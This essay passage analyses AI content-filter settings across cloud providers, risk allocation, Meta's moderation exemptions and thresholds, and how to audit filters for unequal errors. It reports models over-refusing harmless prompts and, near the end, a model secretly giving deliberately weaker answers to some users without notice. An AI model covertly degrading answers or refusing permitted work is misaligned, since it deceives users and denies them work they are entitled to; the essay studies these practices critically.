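Google gives tenants more freedom. Its *Safety settings* lists adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and jailbreaks in the Gemini API, which developers use to access its models. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, all of these filters are off by default. They block content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe it is. Google's example is that "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second worse. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes a version for business customers that can use both probability and severity, which is closer to what the cost rule requires.

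Google also has protections that no customer can switch off or loosen. Its *Understand and configure safety settings* gives child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as examples of what they cover.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells models from several makers through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes how customers can set the filter strength to none, low, medium or high for each of six categories. Choosing "none" removes only Amazon's optional filter, so the model itself may still refuse.

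| | Azure | Gemini API | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the setting measures | Severity | Probability | Confidence that content is harmful |
| Default | Blocks medium and high | Off for recent models | Tenant chooses |
| Loosest setting without approval | Blocks only high | Off | None |
| What a tenant cannot remove alone | Blocking of high-severity content | Built-in protections against severe harms | Checks for child sexual abuse images, monitoring for abuse |

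The names of these settings are confusing. A company that moved from Bedrock to Azure and kept its filters on "high" would go from the strictest setting to the loosest ordinary one, because "high" on Azure means that the filter blocks only the most severe content. Microsoft adds to the confusion by labelling Azure's high setting "most restrictive" in its overview. In a separate guide, Microsoft advises tenants to start with higher severity thresholds and adjust downward, which would mean starting with loose filters if they followed it literally.

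A strict setting can also stop applying without anyone removing it. On Azure, an agent's settings replace those of the model it uses. If a security team puts a strict violence filter on a model and a developer then gives an agent its own looser settings, only the looser ones apply. A developer can also override the usual configuration for a single request by naming a different saved one. A loose configuration created for a test therefore remains usable until somebody deletes it.

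### Who bears the risk

A tenant usually knows its own work better than the provider does, which is a reason to let it choose its own threshold. But others may suffer the harm its choice causes. If a false halt causes a loss of 1 unit and a missed harm causes a loss of 99, the cost rule sets the threshold at 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. If only 9 of those 99 units fall on the tenant, and it counts only its own losses, it will want a threshold of 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. It will then answer requests up to ten times as risky as the provider should allow. If all 99 units fell on the tenant, it would choose 1% out of self-interest.

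This suggests letting customers accept risks that fall on themselves, but not risks that fall on their users or on outsiders. For example, a marketing firm can allow crude language in drafts that only its staff see, because the firm will suffer the embarrassment if a draft gets out. It can't allow instructions for breaking into other companies' computers.

Azure's controls fit this rule poorly in one respect. A tenant needs approval to turn off the hate filter, but any tenant can turn off the filter that detects jailbreaks. Hateful text mostly harms the people who read it, while a successful jailbreak may help someone attack a stranger, so the jailbreak filter should be harder to remove. Turning it off doesn't remove all protection, because Microsoft still monitors for abuse and tenants need separate approval to change that.

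Stricter settings can harm users as well. A counselling service that blocked every mention of self-harm would turn away the people who most need it. Letting customers tighten filters freely is reasonable when users can easily go elsewhere, but less so for a public service.

### A moderation firm, a hospital and a novelist's tool

A content-moderation firm might ask a model to label posts that people have reported on other websites, so its prompts are full of hate and threats. If the filter lets a post through, the model returns a label, and the only people who see the post are staff who would have had to read it anyway. The firm should therefore be able to turn off the filter on prompts while keeping it on answers. On Azure it needs approval to do this, and the loosest setting it can choose without approval still blocks the most severe posts, which the firm most needs to label.

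The answer changes if the firm asks the model to write new hate speech for training the firm's own filter. The model's output is then dangerous, and would harm outsiders if it leaked. The firm also can't accept the risk of handling images of child sexual abuse, because the children in them are outsiders.

A hospital is a harder case. Its doctors ask about overdoses and write notes about suicide attempts, so they will often set off a self-harm filter. A missed harm could injure a patient, and patients are not the tenant, so the rule taken literally forbids the hospital from loosening the filter. But false halts can injure patients too, for instance when a doctor can't get a dose checked in time. The rule needs an exception for cases where the same people bear both kinds of error and a looser filter leaves them better off. The hospital should have to show the provider that both conditions hold,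 and the exception should cover only the doctors' tool. A chatbot that talks directly to patients needs its own, stricter setting.

A tool for novelists writes murders and sex scenes for adults who asked for them. A provider should let adults who knowingly choose such a tool accept risks to themselves, even though the rule again seems to forbid a looser filter because the people who read the drafts are the tool's users. Their consent doesn't cover a child who gets past the age check, a real person whom a user writes into a sex scene, or strangers who could die if a fictional chemist explains how to make a nerve agent. The tool can have looser filters for fictional violence and sex, but not for weapons.

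Google suggests that a developer writing video-game dialogue might allow more content rated "dangerous". It defines that category as content that promotes, facilitates or enables dangerous activities, so the same setting covers both a villain's threats and usable instructions. Google's built-in protections should stop the worst instructions, but milder ones could get through along with the threats. Separate settings would be better, because the threats can at most upset the player, while the instructions may harm other people.

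### How tuning can erode safety

A filter can become less safe over the years even though each exception may be reasonable when the provider grants it. One cause is that missed harms usually don't produce complaints the way false halts do. Rehman (2025), in *Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots*, complained that Azure's filters were blocking phone numbers that people gave to a company's bots, which left its emails and text messages with missing or wrong details. A moderator replied within an hour with advice on adjusting the filters. nonplasmic (2025), in *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, wanted the filters removed completely. Both users knew which filter had caused the problem and where to complain, but someone whose computer is hacked with a model's help will rarely know which model the attacker used, let alone which customer had loosened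 its filter settings.

Exceptions also stay in place after the reasons for them are gone. Suppose a provider grants 100 exceptions at the start of each year, and each year 30% of those still justified stop being so, perhaps because a project ends or a team leaves. If exceptions never expire, the provider will have 500 at the start of the fifth year, and only about 277 will still be justified. Nobody has a reason to report the other 223, since a filter that is too loose doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

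Competition also puts pressure on providers to loosen their filters. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* advises tenants to look for models whose makers permit their use case, then compare how often each one refuses their requests. This is sensible advice for the police analysts, healthcare providers and moderation companies it mentions. But a tenant that tests only its own honest requests doesn't learn how much a model would help an attacker. A provider can reduce refusals by making its filter more accurate or by loosening it, and loosening it takes much less work.

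Google's defaults have moved in the direction we would expect from this argument. In 2024, Google blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe unless a tenant chose otherwise. By 2025, the default for its newer stable models was "Block none", and it is now "Off". Google attributes the current default to the model's inherent safety. If newer models refuse harmful requests more reliably, fewer harmful responses are left for a filter to block, and turning it off may be right. However, the business version returns no safety scores when the filter is off, so a tenant has to turn scoring back on to check this explanation.

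### When attackers move to the loosest tenant

Suppose people make 10,000 harmful attempts on a service. Its strict filter misses 1% of them, and the loose filter that some tenants use misses 20%.

| Share of attempts made through loose tenants | Missed by the strict filter | Missed by the loose filter | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2% | 98 | 40 | 138 |
| 50% | 50 | 1,000 | 1,050 |

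A provider that estimates the effect of the exceptions from current traffic will expect 38 more missed harms, which may seem acceptable if honest tenants can then do their work. But if attackers learn which tenants have looser thresholds and move half of their attempts there, the increase will be 950.

At that point, halving the strict filter's miss rate to 0.5% would prevent only 25 of the 1,050 missed harms. A fixed minimum that kept the loose filter's miss rate to 5% would cut that number to 300.

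Whether half of the attempts would move to a more permissive tenant depends on who is making them. Somebody who loses their temper with a shop's chatbot won't look for a more permissive shop, but a person planning a cyberattack might. If any tenant can turn a filter off, the attacker can open an account and do so themselves. A setting that every tenant controls can protect the users of honest tenants from unpleasant content, but it does little to stop a determined attacker. Protection against deliberate misuse has to come from the fixed minimum, or from a filter that only customers with verified access can loosen.

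### Meta's cross-check program

Facebook and Instagram have tried treating important accounts more leniently. Meta normally removed a post when a filter or a reviewer found that it broke the rules. Under its cross-check program, if the user was on a special list, the post stayed up while more people reviewed it. The program shielded millions of people, according to Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta’s Cross-Check Program*. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* reports that a confidential review in 2019 found favouritism to be widespread and "not publicly defensible". The public learned of this only in 2021, when the Wall Street Journal published documents from a former employee, Frances Haugen.

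The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds to review its decisions, found in its 2022 *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* that a listed user's post could go through as many as five reviews before Meta removed it. If any reviewer decided that the post was acceptable, the process ended and the post stayed up. This rule can greatly increase missed harms. Suppose four reviewers look at a post after the first finding against it, and each wrongly clears one in ten of the harmful posts that reach them. Then 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, of harmful posts would stay up permanently.

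Even posts that Meta eventually removed could do harm before then. A decision took more than five days on average and about twelve days for posts from the United States, and one took 222 days. Meta told the Board that most views happen while a post is new. In one case, a football star posted intimate images of another person without consent, and the post received 56 million views on the two platforms, according to an internal review. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It removed the post but did not impose the normal penalty of disabling the account.

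The Board found that business interests shaped the program more directly than the aim Meta had described, which was to protect people such as journalists in war zones. When deciding whether to list an account, Meta considered how senior an executive would have to deal with a mistake, and a business could qualify by spending enough money. People in the United States and Canada made up 9% of Facebook's monthly users but accounted for 42% of the content in these reviews. Meta also acknowledged that it generally considered preventing false removals more important than limiting views of harmful posts.

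Besides the extra reviews, Meta had automatic exemptions that each stopped it from enforcing a particular rule against a particular account. Different teams granted different exemptions to the same account, and together these blocked a wide variety of penalties. Meta called this the inadvertent result of a decentralised system. An AI provider could make the same mistake if its sales, support and security teams each loosened a different filter for the same customer.

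Meta had a problem with false removals. Reviewers cleared between 30% and 90% of the posts they examined from listed accounts, depending on the period. In 2021 Meta also began selecting some posts for review by their content, regardless of author, and reviewers cleared 70% to 80% of those. But Meta's main measure of success was the share of posts cleared, and it did not show the Board that it tracked whether those decisions were correct. Wrongly clearing a harmful post therefore made the program look more successful.

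Ordinary users got much less from the reviews. Meta's staff had to review listed accounts first, and if they didn't reach an ordinary user's post within about two to four days, Meta applied the original penalty. Since most of the posts they did review were acceptable, many of these penalties were probably mistakes. Fixing errors for important customers first can leave a provider with less time and less reason to fix the filter for everyone else.

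Meta accepted many of the Board's 32 recommendations in full or in part. In a record of its responses last updated in October 2024, Meta reports that it checks most listed accounts every year, removes some extremely severe posts while a review is pending, and had committed to eliminating the backlog. The Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* credits the Board's recommendations with key changes. But Engadget's *Meta agrees to change VIP 'cross-check' program* reports that Meta would not disclose who was on the list, arguing that attackers might target those accounts or try to game the system. Meta also declined to remove accounts from the list solely for repeatedly breaking the rules, although violations can lead to an earlier check.

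Cross-check is an inexact precedent, because Meta chose which accounts to favour and users could not change the settings. But it is good evidence that a company can know about a problem with its exceptions for years without fixing it. It also suggests that outside scrutiny helps, since many of the changes came after the Wall Street Journal's articles and the Board's inquiry.

### Safeguards that became stricter

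Some AI providers have tightened their controls without a scandal of that kind. Azure's jailbreak filter was off by default in about 2024 and is now on by default. Over the same period, Azure's default for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm has stayed at medium, despite complaints from customers that it was too strict.

Amazon has tightened its monitoring of several advanced models on Bedrock. In April 2026, AWS stated that its abuse detection there was fully automated, with no human review and no storage of prompts or answers. By November, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* stated that AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, and that its staff may review what the automated system flags. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic.

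Together with Google's looser defaults, these changes suggest that erosion depends on the kind of harm. Providers have given tenants more control over offensive content while keeping a closer watch for serious misuse, which is roughly consistent with the rule about who bears the risk. But this evidence covers only the policies behind a few settings at three companies, and it doesn't show how many harmful requests got through.

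### Limits on exceptions

A fixed minimum is the most important limit because it restricts how much attackers can gain by moving to a customer with looser settings. It should cover severe harms to outsiders, and no later setting should be able to override it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes how a company can do something similar internally. Since April 2026, a central team has been able to impose filters on all of the company's accounts. Individual teams cannot change these filters, but they can add their own for particular applications.

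A fixed minimum can also be too broad. If it covered all violent or hateful content, the moderation firm could not do its work and would probably move to a provider with weaker rules. Bell's startup could face the same problem under Azure's current policy. A provider with a broad minimum therefore needs an approval process that small companies can use.

Exceptions should end on a set date unless somebody renews them. Most of Meta's list entries expired after a year, but those for politicians and government bodies had no default expiry. Meta later said it checked some former officials only every three years. AWS handles this better by exempting some customers from its 30-day storage of Fable traffic only until 31 December 2026, after which the normal rule applies unless AWS changes it. In the earlier example, requiring annual renewal would remove the 223 outdated exceptions, though the provider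 would have to review several hundred requests a year.

The provider should record who loosened a filter, when and why. It should also keep the stricter filter running without letting it block anything. Databricks, a data and AI company, describes a mode that does this in *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*. The mode is intended for testing a new filter, but it would work equally well after a tenant loosens an old one. If the stricter filter would have stopped 500 requests in a month, reviewers could read them and count how many were harmful. According to AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*, Bedrock tenants can choose to detect harmful content without blocking it, and a provider could make that the only alternative to blocking.

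Even a well-kept record can become misleading if a tenant resells its access. If the moderation firm sells its loosely filtered model to the public as a general chatbot, the reason for the exception no longer applies, but the provider's records still list the tenant as a moderation firm. An exception should therefore cover one named application and end if the tenant lets other companies write the prompts.

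Monitoring needs to cover many customers because attackers can spread their requests across them. If someone sends one suspicious question through each of 200 customers' products, only the provider could see all 200. Databricks' filters check one message at a time, and the company warns that they can't detect an attack that escalates gradually. Monitoring conversations across customers could detect one, but it requires the provider to store conversations that hospitals and banks may want to keep private. Even then, neither AWS nor Anthropic would see the whole of an attack that used both Bedrock and Anthropic's own service, because AWS does not share stored Fable conversations with Anthropic.

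### Who answers for the harm

The providers' terms put most of the responsibility on the customer. AWS tells customers that they are responsible for the content they and their users generate. Microsoft makes them responsible for making sure their applications follow its code of conduct. Microsoft also promises to protect customers against certain copyright claims, but in some cases only if they keep particular filters on.

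These terms divide responsibility between the provider and the tenant. An injured outsider never agreed to them and may be able to sue either company, depending on the country's law. If the tenant is a startup with little money, a contract that makes it responsible will do little to get the victim compensated.

A fair division of responsibility would depend on what each side chose and what it could have known. The tenant should be primarily responsible for harm from a looser setting it selected, because it decided to take the risk and knew its users best. The provider should be responsible when the fixed minimum fails, or when it could have seen a pattern of abuse across tenants that no single tenant could see. The provider should share responsibility for any exception it approved individually, as it might for the hospital, and for any self-service setting that exposes outsiders to serious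 harm, since it chose to offer that setting to everyone.

A provider could require customers to carry insurance before it loosens a filter that protects outsiders. The insurer would charge more for riskier settings, so the customer would pay for some of the risk it creates for other people. This would work for ordinary harms such as fraud or a hacked company. But no insurer could cover a pandemic, so buying insurance should not allow a customer to loosen the filters that guard against one.

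## Auditing filters for unequal protection

To find out whether a provider's filter fails some people more often than others, someone has to count its errors for each group. Contracts and insurance settle who pays after a filter fails, but they don't help the provider detect this difference.

### Halted too often or left exposed

A filter can fail a group by stopping too many harmless requests from members of the group, or by letting through too many requests that lead to harm against them. The harmful requests can come from anyone, since a chatbot's insulting joke about disabled people harms them no matter who asked for it.

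A filter that handles one dialect badly can halt more harmless messages and miss more harmful ones in that dialect than in another, even at the same threshold. It may give friendly slang a high score because the words resemble an insult, and give a real insult a low score because the word was rare in its training data. Moving the threshold reduces one of these failures but increases the other. In a hypothetical example, people write 10,000 harmless and 100 harmful messages in each of two dialects, and the filter halts every message that scores above 50.

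| | Familiar dialect | Unfamiliar dialect |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless messages stopped | 100 (1%) | 400 (4%) |
| Harmful messages let through | 10 (10%) | 30 (30%) |

An auditor who counted only false halts would probably recommend a looser threshold for the unfamiliar dialect, which would leave its speakers more exposed to harms the filter misses. To reduce both false halts and missed harms, the provider needs a filter that handles the dialect better.

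### An audit of 21 models

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 language models whose weights anyone can download. They tested the models' own refusals rather than separate filters, but filters can make the same two kinds of error. They collected more than 7.1 million responses to four sets of test prompts. Two of the 21 models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, then classified each response, including their own, as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer.

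One of the four sets, OR-Bench, contains about 80,000 harmless prompts that look dangerous and 655 harmful ones. The results varied enormously.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all the models, the correlation between the two errors was almost zero. Airavata, an Indian model, refused two fifths of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. A high refusal rate is poor evidence that a model protects anyone. But the small differences in the last column mean little because, with 655 harmful prompts, Qwen's 0.16% is about one unsafe answer and Llama's 0.30% is about two.

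Al Hasan and Biswas compared refusal rates across groups using ToxiGen, a set of about 251,000 prompts that mention thirteen groups. Half of the prompts are hateful. If one group's prompts were hateful more often than another's, its refusal rate would be higher for that reason alone, so they recalculated each group's rate as if every group had the same share of hateful prompts. In ToxiGen, this changed no group's rate by more than about 1.2 percentage points.

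Llama-3.1-8B made both kinds of error more often than usual on prompts about Jewish people. It refused 16.32% of the harmless ones, compared with 8.61% of harmless prompts overall. It also gave unsafe answers to 0.19% of the hateful ones, nearly its highest rate for any group, compared with 0.04% for hateful prompts about Muslims. The older Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

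Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models protect disabled people less well than prominent racial and religious groups. Their audit is good evidence of this for one model, Airavata, but weak evidence of a general pattern. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 8.99% of hateful prompts about mental disability, compared with 3.69% for Jewish people and 3.00% for Black people. It is the only model that clearly did worst on mental disability. The other models' published figures average 0.36% for mental disability and 0.28% for physical disability, compared with 0.39% for Jewish people, 0.35% for Black people and 0.24% for Muslims. One of these models, DeepSeek-R1-7B, gave fewer unsafe answers about mental disability than about any other group.

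Another source of doubt is that the judges agreed closely on refusals but much less on unsafe answers. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's rate of unsafe answers at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%, a difference far larger than most of the gaps between groups. One of the researchers inspected 50 answers on which the judges had supposedly disagreed, and sided with the first judge on 47 and the second on 41. Those numbers can't both be right if the judges disagreed on all 50. The audit also covered only English prompts and left out closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT.

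Earlier systems had similar faults. Al Hasan and Biswas describe toxicity filters that treated any mention of a group as a sign of harm because their training data was skewed. They cite Sap and colleagues (2019), who found that hate-speech filters were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive as tweets by others. The labels were part of the problem, since annotators marked fewer tweets in African American English as offensive after the researchers pointed out the dialect.

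Refusals can also depend on who seems to be asking. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) gave GPT-3.5 invented user biographies and found that the model was more likely to refuse requests for censored or illegal information from users who were young, female or Asian American. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so this finding doesn't show how current models behave, but it is a reason to run the same test on them. Al Hasan and Biswas varied whom the prompts were about but not who sent them, so their audit would have missed this kind of bias. They cite a 2025 audit in which Chehbouni and colleagues found that trade-offs in safety training data can still make models treat groups differently.

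### Meta's three thresholds

The best-documented case of a company setting different thresholds for different populations comes from Instagram. Hateful comments surged after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Newley, 2023), which gives the opening of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Meta tightened its filters across the region. When hateful comments kept coming, especially from the Palestinian territories, Meta tightened the filters again only in those territories.

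US senator Elizabeth Warren set out the newspaper's figures in a letter to Meta that December. The last column below shows the ratio that each threshold *t* implies, calculated as (1 − *t*) / *t*.

| Origin of the comment | Confidence needed to hide it | Badness of a missed harm, if a false halt counts as 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most of the world | 80% | 0.25 |
| Much of the Middle East | 40% | 1.5 |
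| Palestinian territories | 25% | 3 |

If the scores were accurate, then relative to a false halt, Meta was treating a hateful comment from the Palestinian territories as twelve times as bad as it normally would, and twice as bad as one from Israel or Lebanon. Meta would hide a comment with a 30% chance of breaking the rules if it came from Ramallah but not if it came from Tel Aviv, even though about seven in ten comments with that score would be harmless.

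The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) repeats the 80% and 25% figures, but it took them from the same newspaper article. Other sources confirm the decision but not the numbers. According to the BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories*, leaked messages show that an engineer warned of "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users". Meta confirmed the measure to the BBC and said a spike in hateful content from the territories had made it necessary. The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* adds that Meta lowered its thresholds for removing content from Israel and Gaza in all languages, accepting that it would wrongly remove more harmless posts.

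Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that Meta set a lower threshold in the Palestinian territories because, by its account, more comments there broke its rules, and it needed the lower threshold to match its results in other regions. This argument can be read in two ways, one much better than the other.

The better argument for the lower thresholds is that the surge had made the scores too low. If Meta had calibrated its filter on ordinary traffic, it would have had to lower the cutoff after a jump in the base rate to keep acting at the same true probability. A score of 40% would mean a true probability of 80% if the odds that a comment was hateful had risen sixfold, and a score of 25% would mean the same if they had risen twelvefold. Ynetnews mentions a five- to tenfold increase in comments in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories, but doesn't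 make clear whether these were hateful comments or all comments. If they were hateful comments and the total had not grown much, the 40% threshold would be easy to defend, but the 25% threshold would still require a larger jump among Palestinians than the reported range.

On the other reading, Meta wanted the same amount of visible hate in every region. Suppose two regions each produce 100,000 comments, of which 1,000 are hateful in the first and 3,000 in the second, and the filter misses 30% of the hateful ones. That leaves 300 hateful comments visible in the first region and 900 in the second. To cut the 900 to 300, the filter can miss only 10% in the second region, which requires a much lower threshold there. Readers in both regions would then see the same amount of hate, but innocent commenters in the second region would have many more of their comments hidden because other people there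 post more hate.

Hiding a comment is milder than removing it, because a reader can still reveal it with a click. A false halt therefore does less harm, which justifies a somewhat lower threshold, but this reasoning applies equally in every region.

### Arabic scores and a missing Hebrew filter

Both readings assume that a score of 25% means about the same in Palestinian Arabic as elsewhere, but Meta had reason to doubt this. On the Oversight Board's recommendation, Meta had commissioned the consultancy BSR to review how it handled an earlier outbreak of violence, in May 2021. The review, published in 2022, found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, after adjusting for the number of speakers. Two possible causes were that the Arabic filters made more errors on Palestinian Arabic and that posts went to reviewers who didn't know the dialect.

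Meta left up more rule-breaking posts in Hebrew than in Arabic because it had a filter for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking reviewers shortly before the violence. It also wrongly removed posts from Israeli accounts and missed incitement against Israelis.

BSR's findings about missed harms are less certain than those about false removals. Meta had no specific measure of harmful content it failed to remove, and no data on how common such content was in each country. BSR therefore based its conclusion about Hebrew on internal documents and interviews.

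Meta later built a Hebrew filter. The Intercept reports that in October 2023 the company acknowledged internally that it had not been using the filter on Instagram comments, because it lacked enough data for the filter to work properly. Without scores to compare with it, the 40% threshold did little for people targeted by Hebrew comments. An auditor who looked only at the settings would have seen a stricter rule for Palestinians and a moderately strict one for Israelis, and would have underestimated the gap in practice.

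Several organisations collected examples of content that Meta suppressed. The Intercept reviewed hidden comments that contained only flags, hearts or hashtags such as #Gaza. Meta maintained that it hides the Palestinian flag only in offensive contexts. Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) documents 1,050 cases of suppressed content, all but one in support of Palestinians. Kishtwari (2026), in *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds*, reports on a later study of 3,520 cases submitted to the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh.

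These collections prove that the errors happened, but they can't be used to estimate how often. People sent in their own cases, and those who follow a human rights organisation are more likely to hear of its appeal for evidence. Human Rights Watch warns that its cases may not reflect the overall distribution. To calculate a false-halt rate, an auditor would also need to know how many harmless comments Instagram left alone.

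The BBC compared engagement with news organisations' Facebook pages in the years before and after the attack. Engagement fell by 77% for 20 Palestinian organisations, while it rose by 37% for 20 Israeli ones and by nearly 100% for 30 Arabic-language ones based elsewhere. The rise for the other Arabic-language pages makes it unlikely that language alone explains the Palestinian drop. But engagement also depends on Facebook's recommendations and on what each page posts, so the figures don't isolate the effect of any filter.

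Meta described its thresholds as temporary, but it had not returned them to their earlier levels by 11 December 2023, according to the Oversight Board. A year later, Meta told the BBC that it had reversed the changes but did not say when. Meta did soften a related measure by withholding the strikes that normally lead to account restrictions when it automatically removed copies of banned videos. A provider that lowers a threshold in an emergency could likewise withhold penalties for everything the lower threshold catches.

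### Looser filters after January 2025

In January 2025, Meta began to require more confidence before removing content. It kept searching for illegal and highly severe material but relied more on user reports for lesser violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes, and that the company halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. Over the same period, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% of Facebook views, which Meta attributes partly to its effort to reduce mistakes.

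The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied nearly 8 million Facebook comments addressed to 100 members of Congress. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, threats rose from 1,800 in the six months before Meta reduced moderation to 7,600 in the six months after. But total comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta had started recommending more political content. Per comment, threats rose by about two thirds and bullying didn't rise. The researchers' AI labels were right only about 79% of the time, and Meta disputes the findings. Still, a politician who gets four times as many threats is worse off, even if supportive comments have also multiplied.

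Meta's published accuracy figures have improved, but they are averages, which can hide a very poor result in a small group. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. If only 60% of removals are correct in a dialect that accounts for 5% of them, and 95% are correct in all other languages and dialects, the overall figure is still 93%.

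In its last update on BSR's recommendations, Meta (2025) reports that since November 2024 it has sent Arabic posts to reviewers likely to know the dialect. It expects this to reduce errors but gives no error rates. Citing limited resources, it also decided not to track how much hateful content targets each protected group, such as Jews, Muslims or gay people. Without that information, Meta can't tell whether the looser thresholds left some groups more exposed than others.

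### How to run an audit

Instagram's filters hide comments and an AI provider's filters stop requests, but an auditor can examine both in the same way.

1. Choose the groups. They should include the people who send requests and the people whom harmful answers would target. Dialects, languages, disabilities and small tenants are easy to overlook, and a small tenant may be unable to get a faulty filter loosened, as under Azure's approval rules.
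2. Collect harmless and harmful requests separately for each group, and have people who know the group's language label them without seeing the filter's verdict.
3. Run the filter and compare both error rates between groups.
4. Check calibration by comparing scores with the share of requests that were harmful, using a sample with the same mix as real traffic.
5. Repeat the audit after any change to the filter, the threshold or the model behind it.

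Matched requests make the third step more precise. An auditor can write the same question in two dialects, or ask it once as a man and once as a woman, and see whether the filter's decision changes. Since the meaning is the same, different base rates can't explain a change in the decision. But translated requests may sound unnatural, so the auditor also needs real ones.

The last step matters because a filter's accuracy can change suddenly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug in late 2025 that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. If a bug like that affected only one language, the overall figures might hardly change.

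### How many requests an audit needs

Suppose a filter wrongly stops 1% of harmless requests from one group and 2% from another. With 100 requests from each group, the auditor would expect one false halt and two, which could easily be chance. The number needed from each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting one that does. With rates of 1% and 2%, this gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 harmless requests per group.

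A small team can do this in a few weeks for harmless requests, which are plentiful, but harmful requests are scarce. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the team would have to read about 2.3 million randomly chosen requests per group to find 2,300 harmful ones.

Differences between groups are easier to detect when miss rates are high. Telling a 10% miss rate from a 20% one takes only about 200 harmful requests per group, though finding them still means reading 200,000 requests chosen at random. Having many groups makes detection harder. Ten groups give 45 pairwise comparisons, and at the 5% level about two of them would look significant by chance. The simplest correction, dividing the 5% by 45, raises the number of harmful requests needed per group from 2,300 to about 5,000.

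An auditor can avoid most of the reading by asking specialists to write harmful requests for each group. The audit then tests the filter only against attacks the specialists thought of, and they may know one group's slang better than another's.

Another option is to read mainly requests that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most common. Suppose a filter let through a million requests, 10,000 of them with scores just below the threshold. Reviewers read 1,000 of those and find 20 harmful ones, which suggests about 200 in that band. They then read 1,000 of the other 990,000 and find none. That result is compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or nearly 3,000 missed harmful requests. Finding examples of misses near the threshold takes little reading, but it can't establish that low-scoring requests are safe, and those will include insults in any dialect whose insults the filter doesn't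 recognise.

### What a gap means

An auditor has to consider both error rates together with calibration, because the impossibility theorems showed that unequal error rates don't prove that a filter is faulty.

| False halts | Missed harms | Scores in this group | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | More | Right or wrong | The filter separates harmful from harmless badly | Better training data and labels |
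| More | Fewer | Too high | Miscalibration | Correct the scores |
| More | Fewer | Right | Higher base rate, or a stricter threshold | Check the threshold, then make halts less disruptive |
| Fewer | More | Too low | Miscalibration | Correct the scores |

The first row needs the most attention because it is the easiest to misdiagnose. Multicalibration would correct the scores, but it can't give the filter information it lacks. If the filter can't distinguish an insult from a joke in some dialect, it would still give both the same middling score after the correction.

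In October 2023, Palestinian commenters may have faced both a filter that handled their dialect poorly (first row) and a stricter threshold than their neighbours' (third row). Restoring the threshold would have fixed only part of the problem.

### Hidden halts

People can report a false halt only if they know it happened. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its biology and cybersecurity filters notified users whenever a weaker model took over, but a filter aimed at people building advanced AI models gave no notice. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model kept answering these users' requests but deliberately gave weaker answers. Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document, where it estimated that the filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

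Researchers and developers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice appalling. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. The day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff".

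A filter that secretly gives a weak but plausible answer can be harder to evade than one that visibly halts, because users may not realise that they should reword the request and try again. But secrecy also makes a false halt more damaging, since an innocent researcher might build on the weak answer for weeks or conclude that a good idea doesn't work. Under the cost rule, this extra damage calls for a higher threshold, so a hidden filter should stop fewer requests than a visible one.

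The 0.03% figure also understates the problem for the people affected. If one user in 200 works on training AI models, and all the weakened answers went to those users, about 6% of their requests would have been affected. The provider also has a conflict of interest, since some of the people it wrongly hinders are its competitors, which is a good reason to have an outsider audit this filter.

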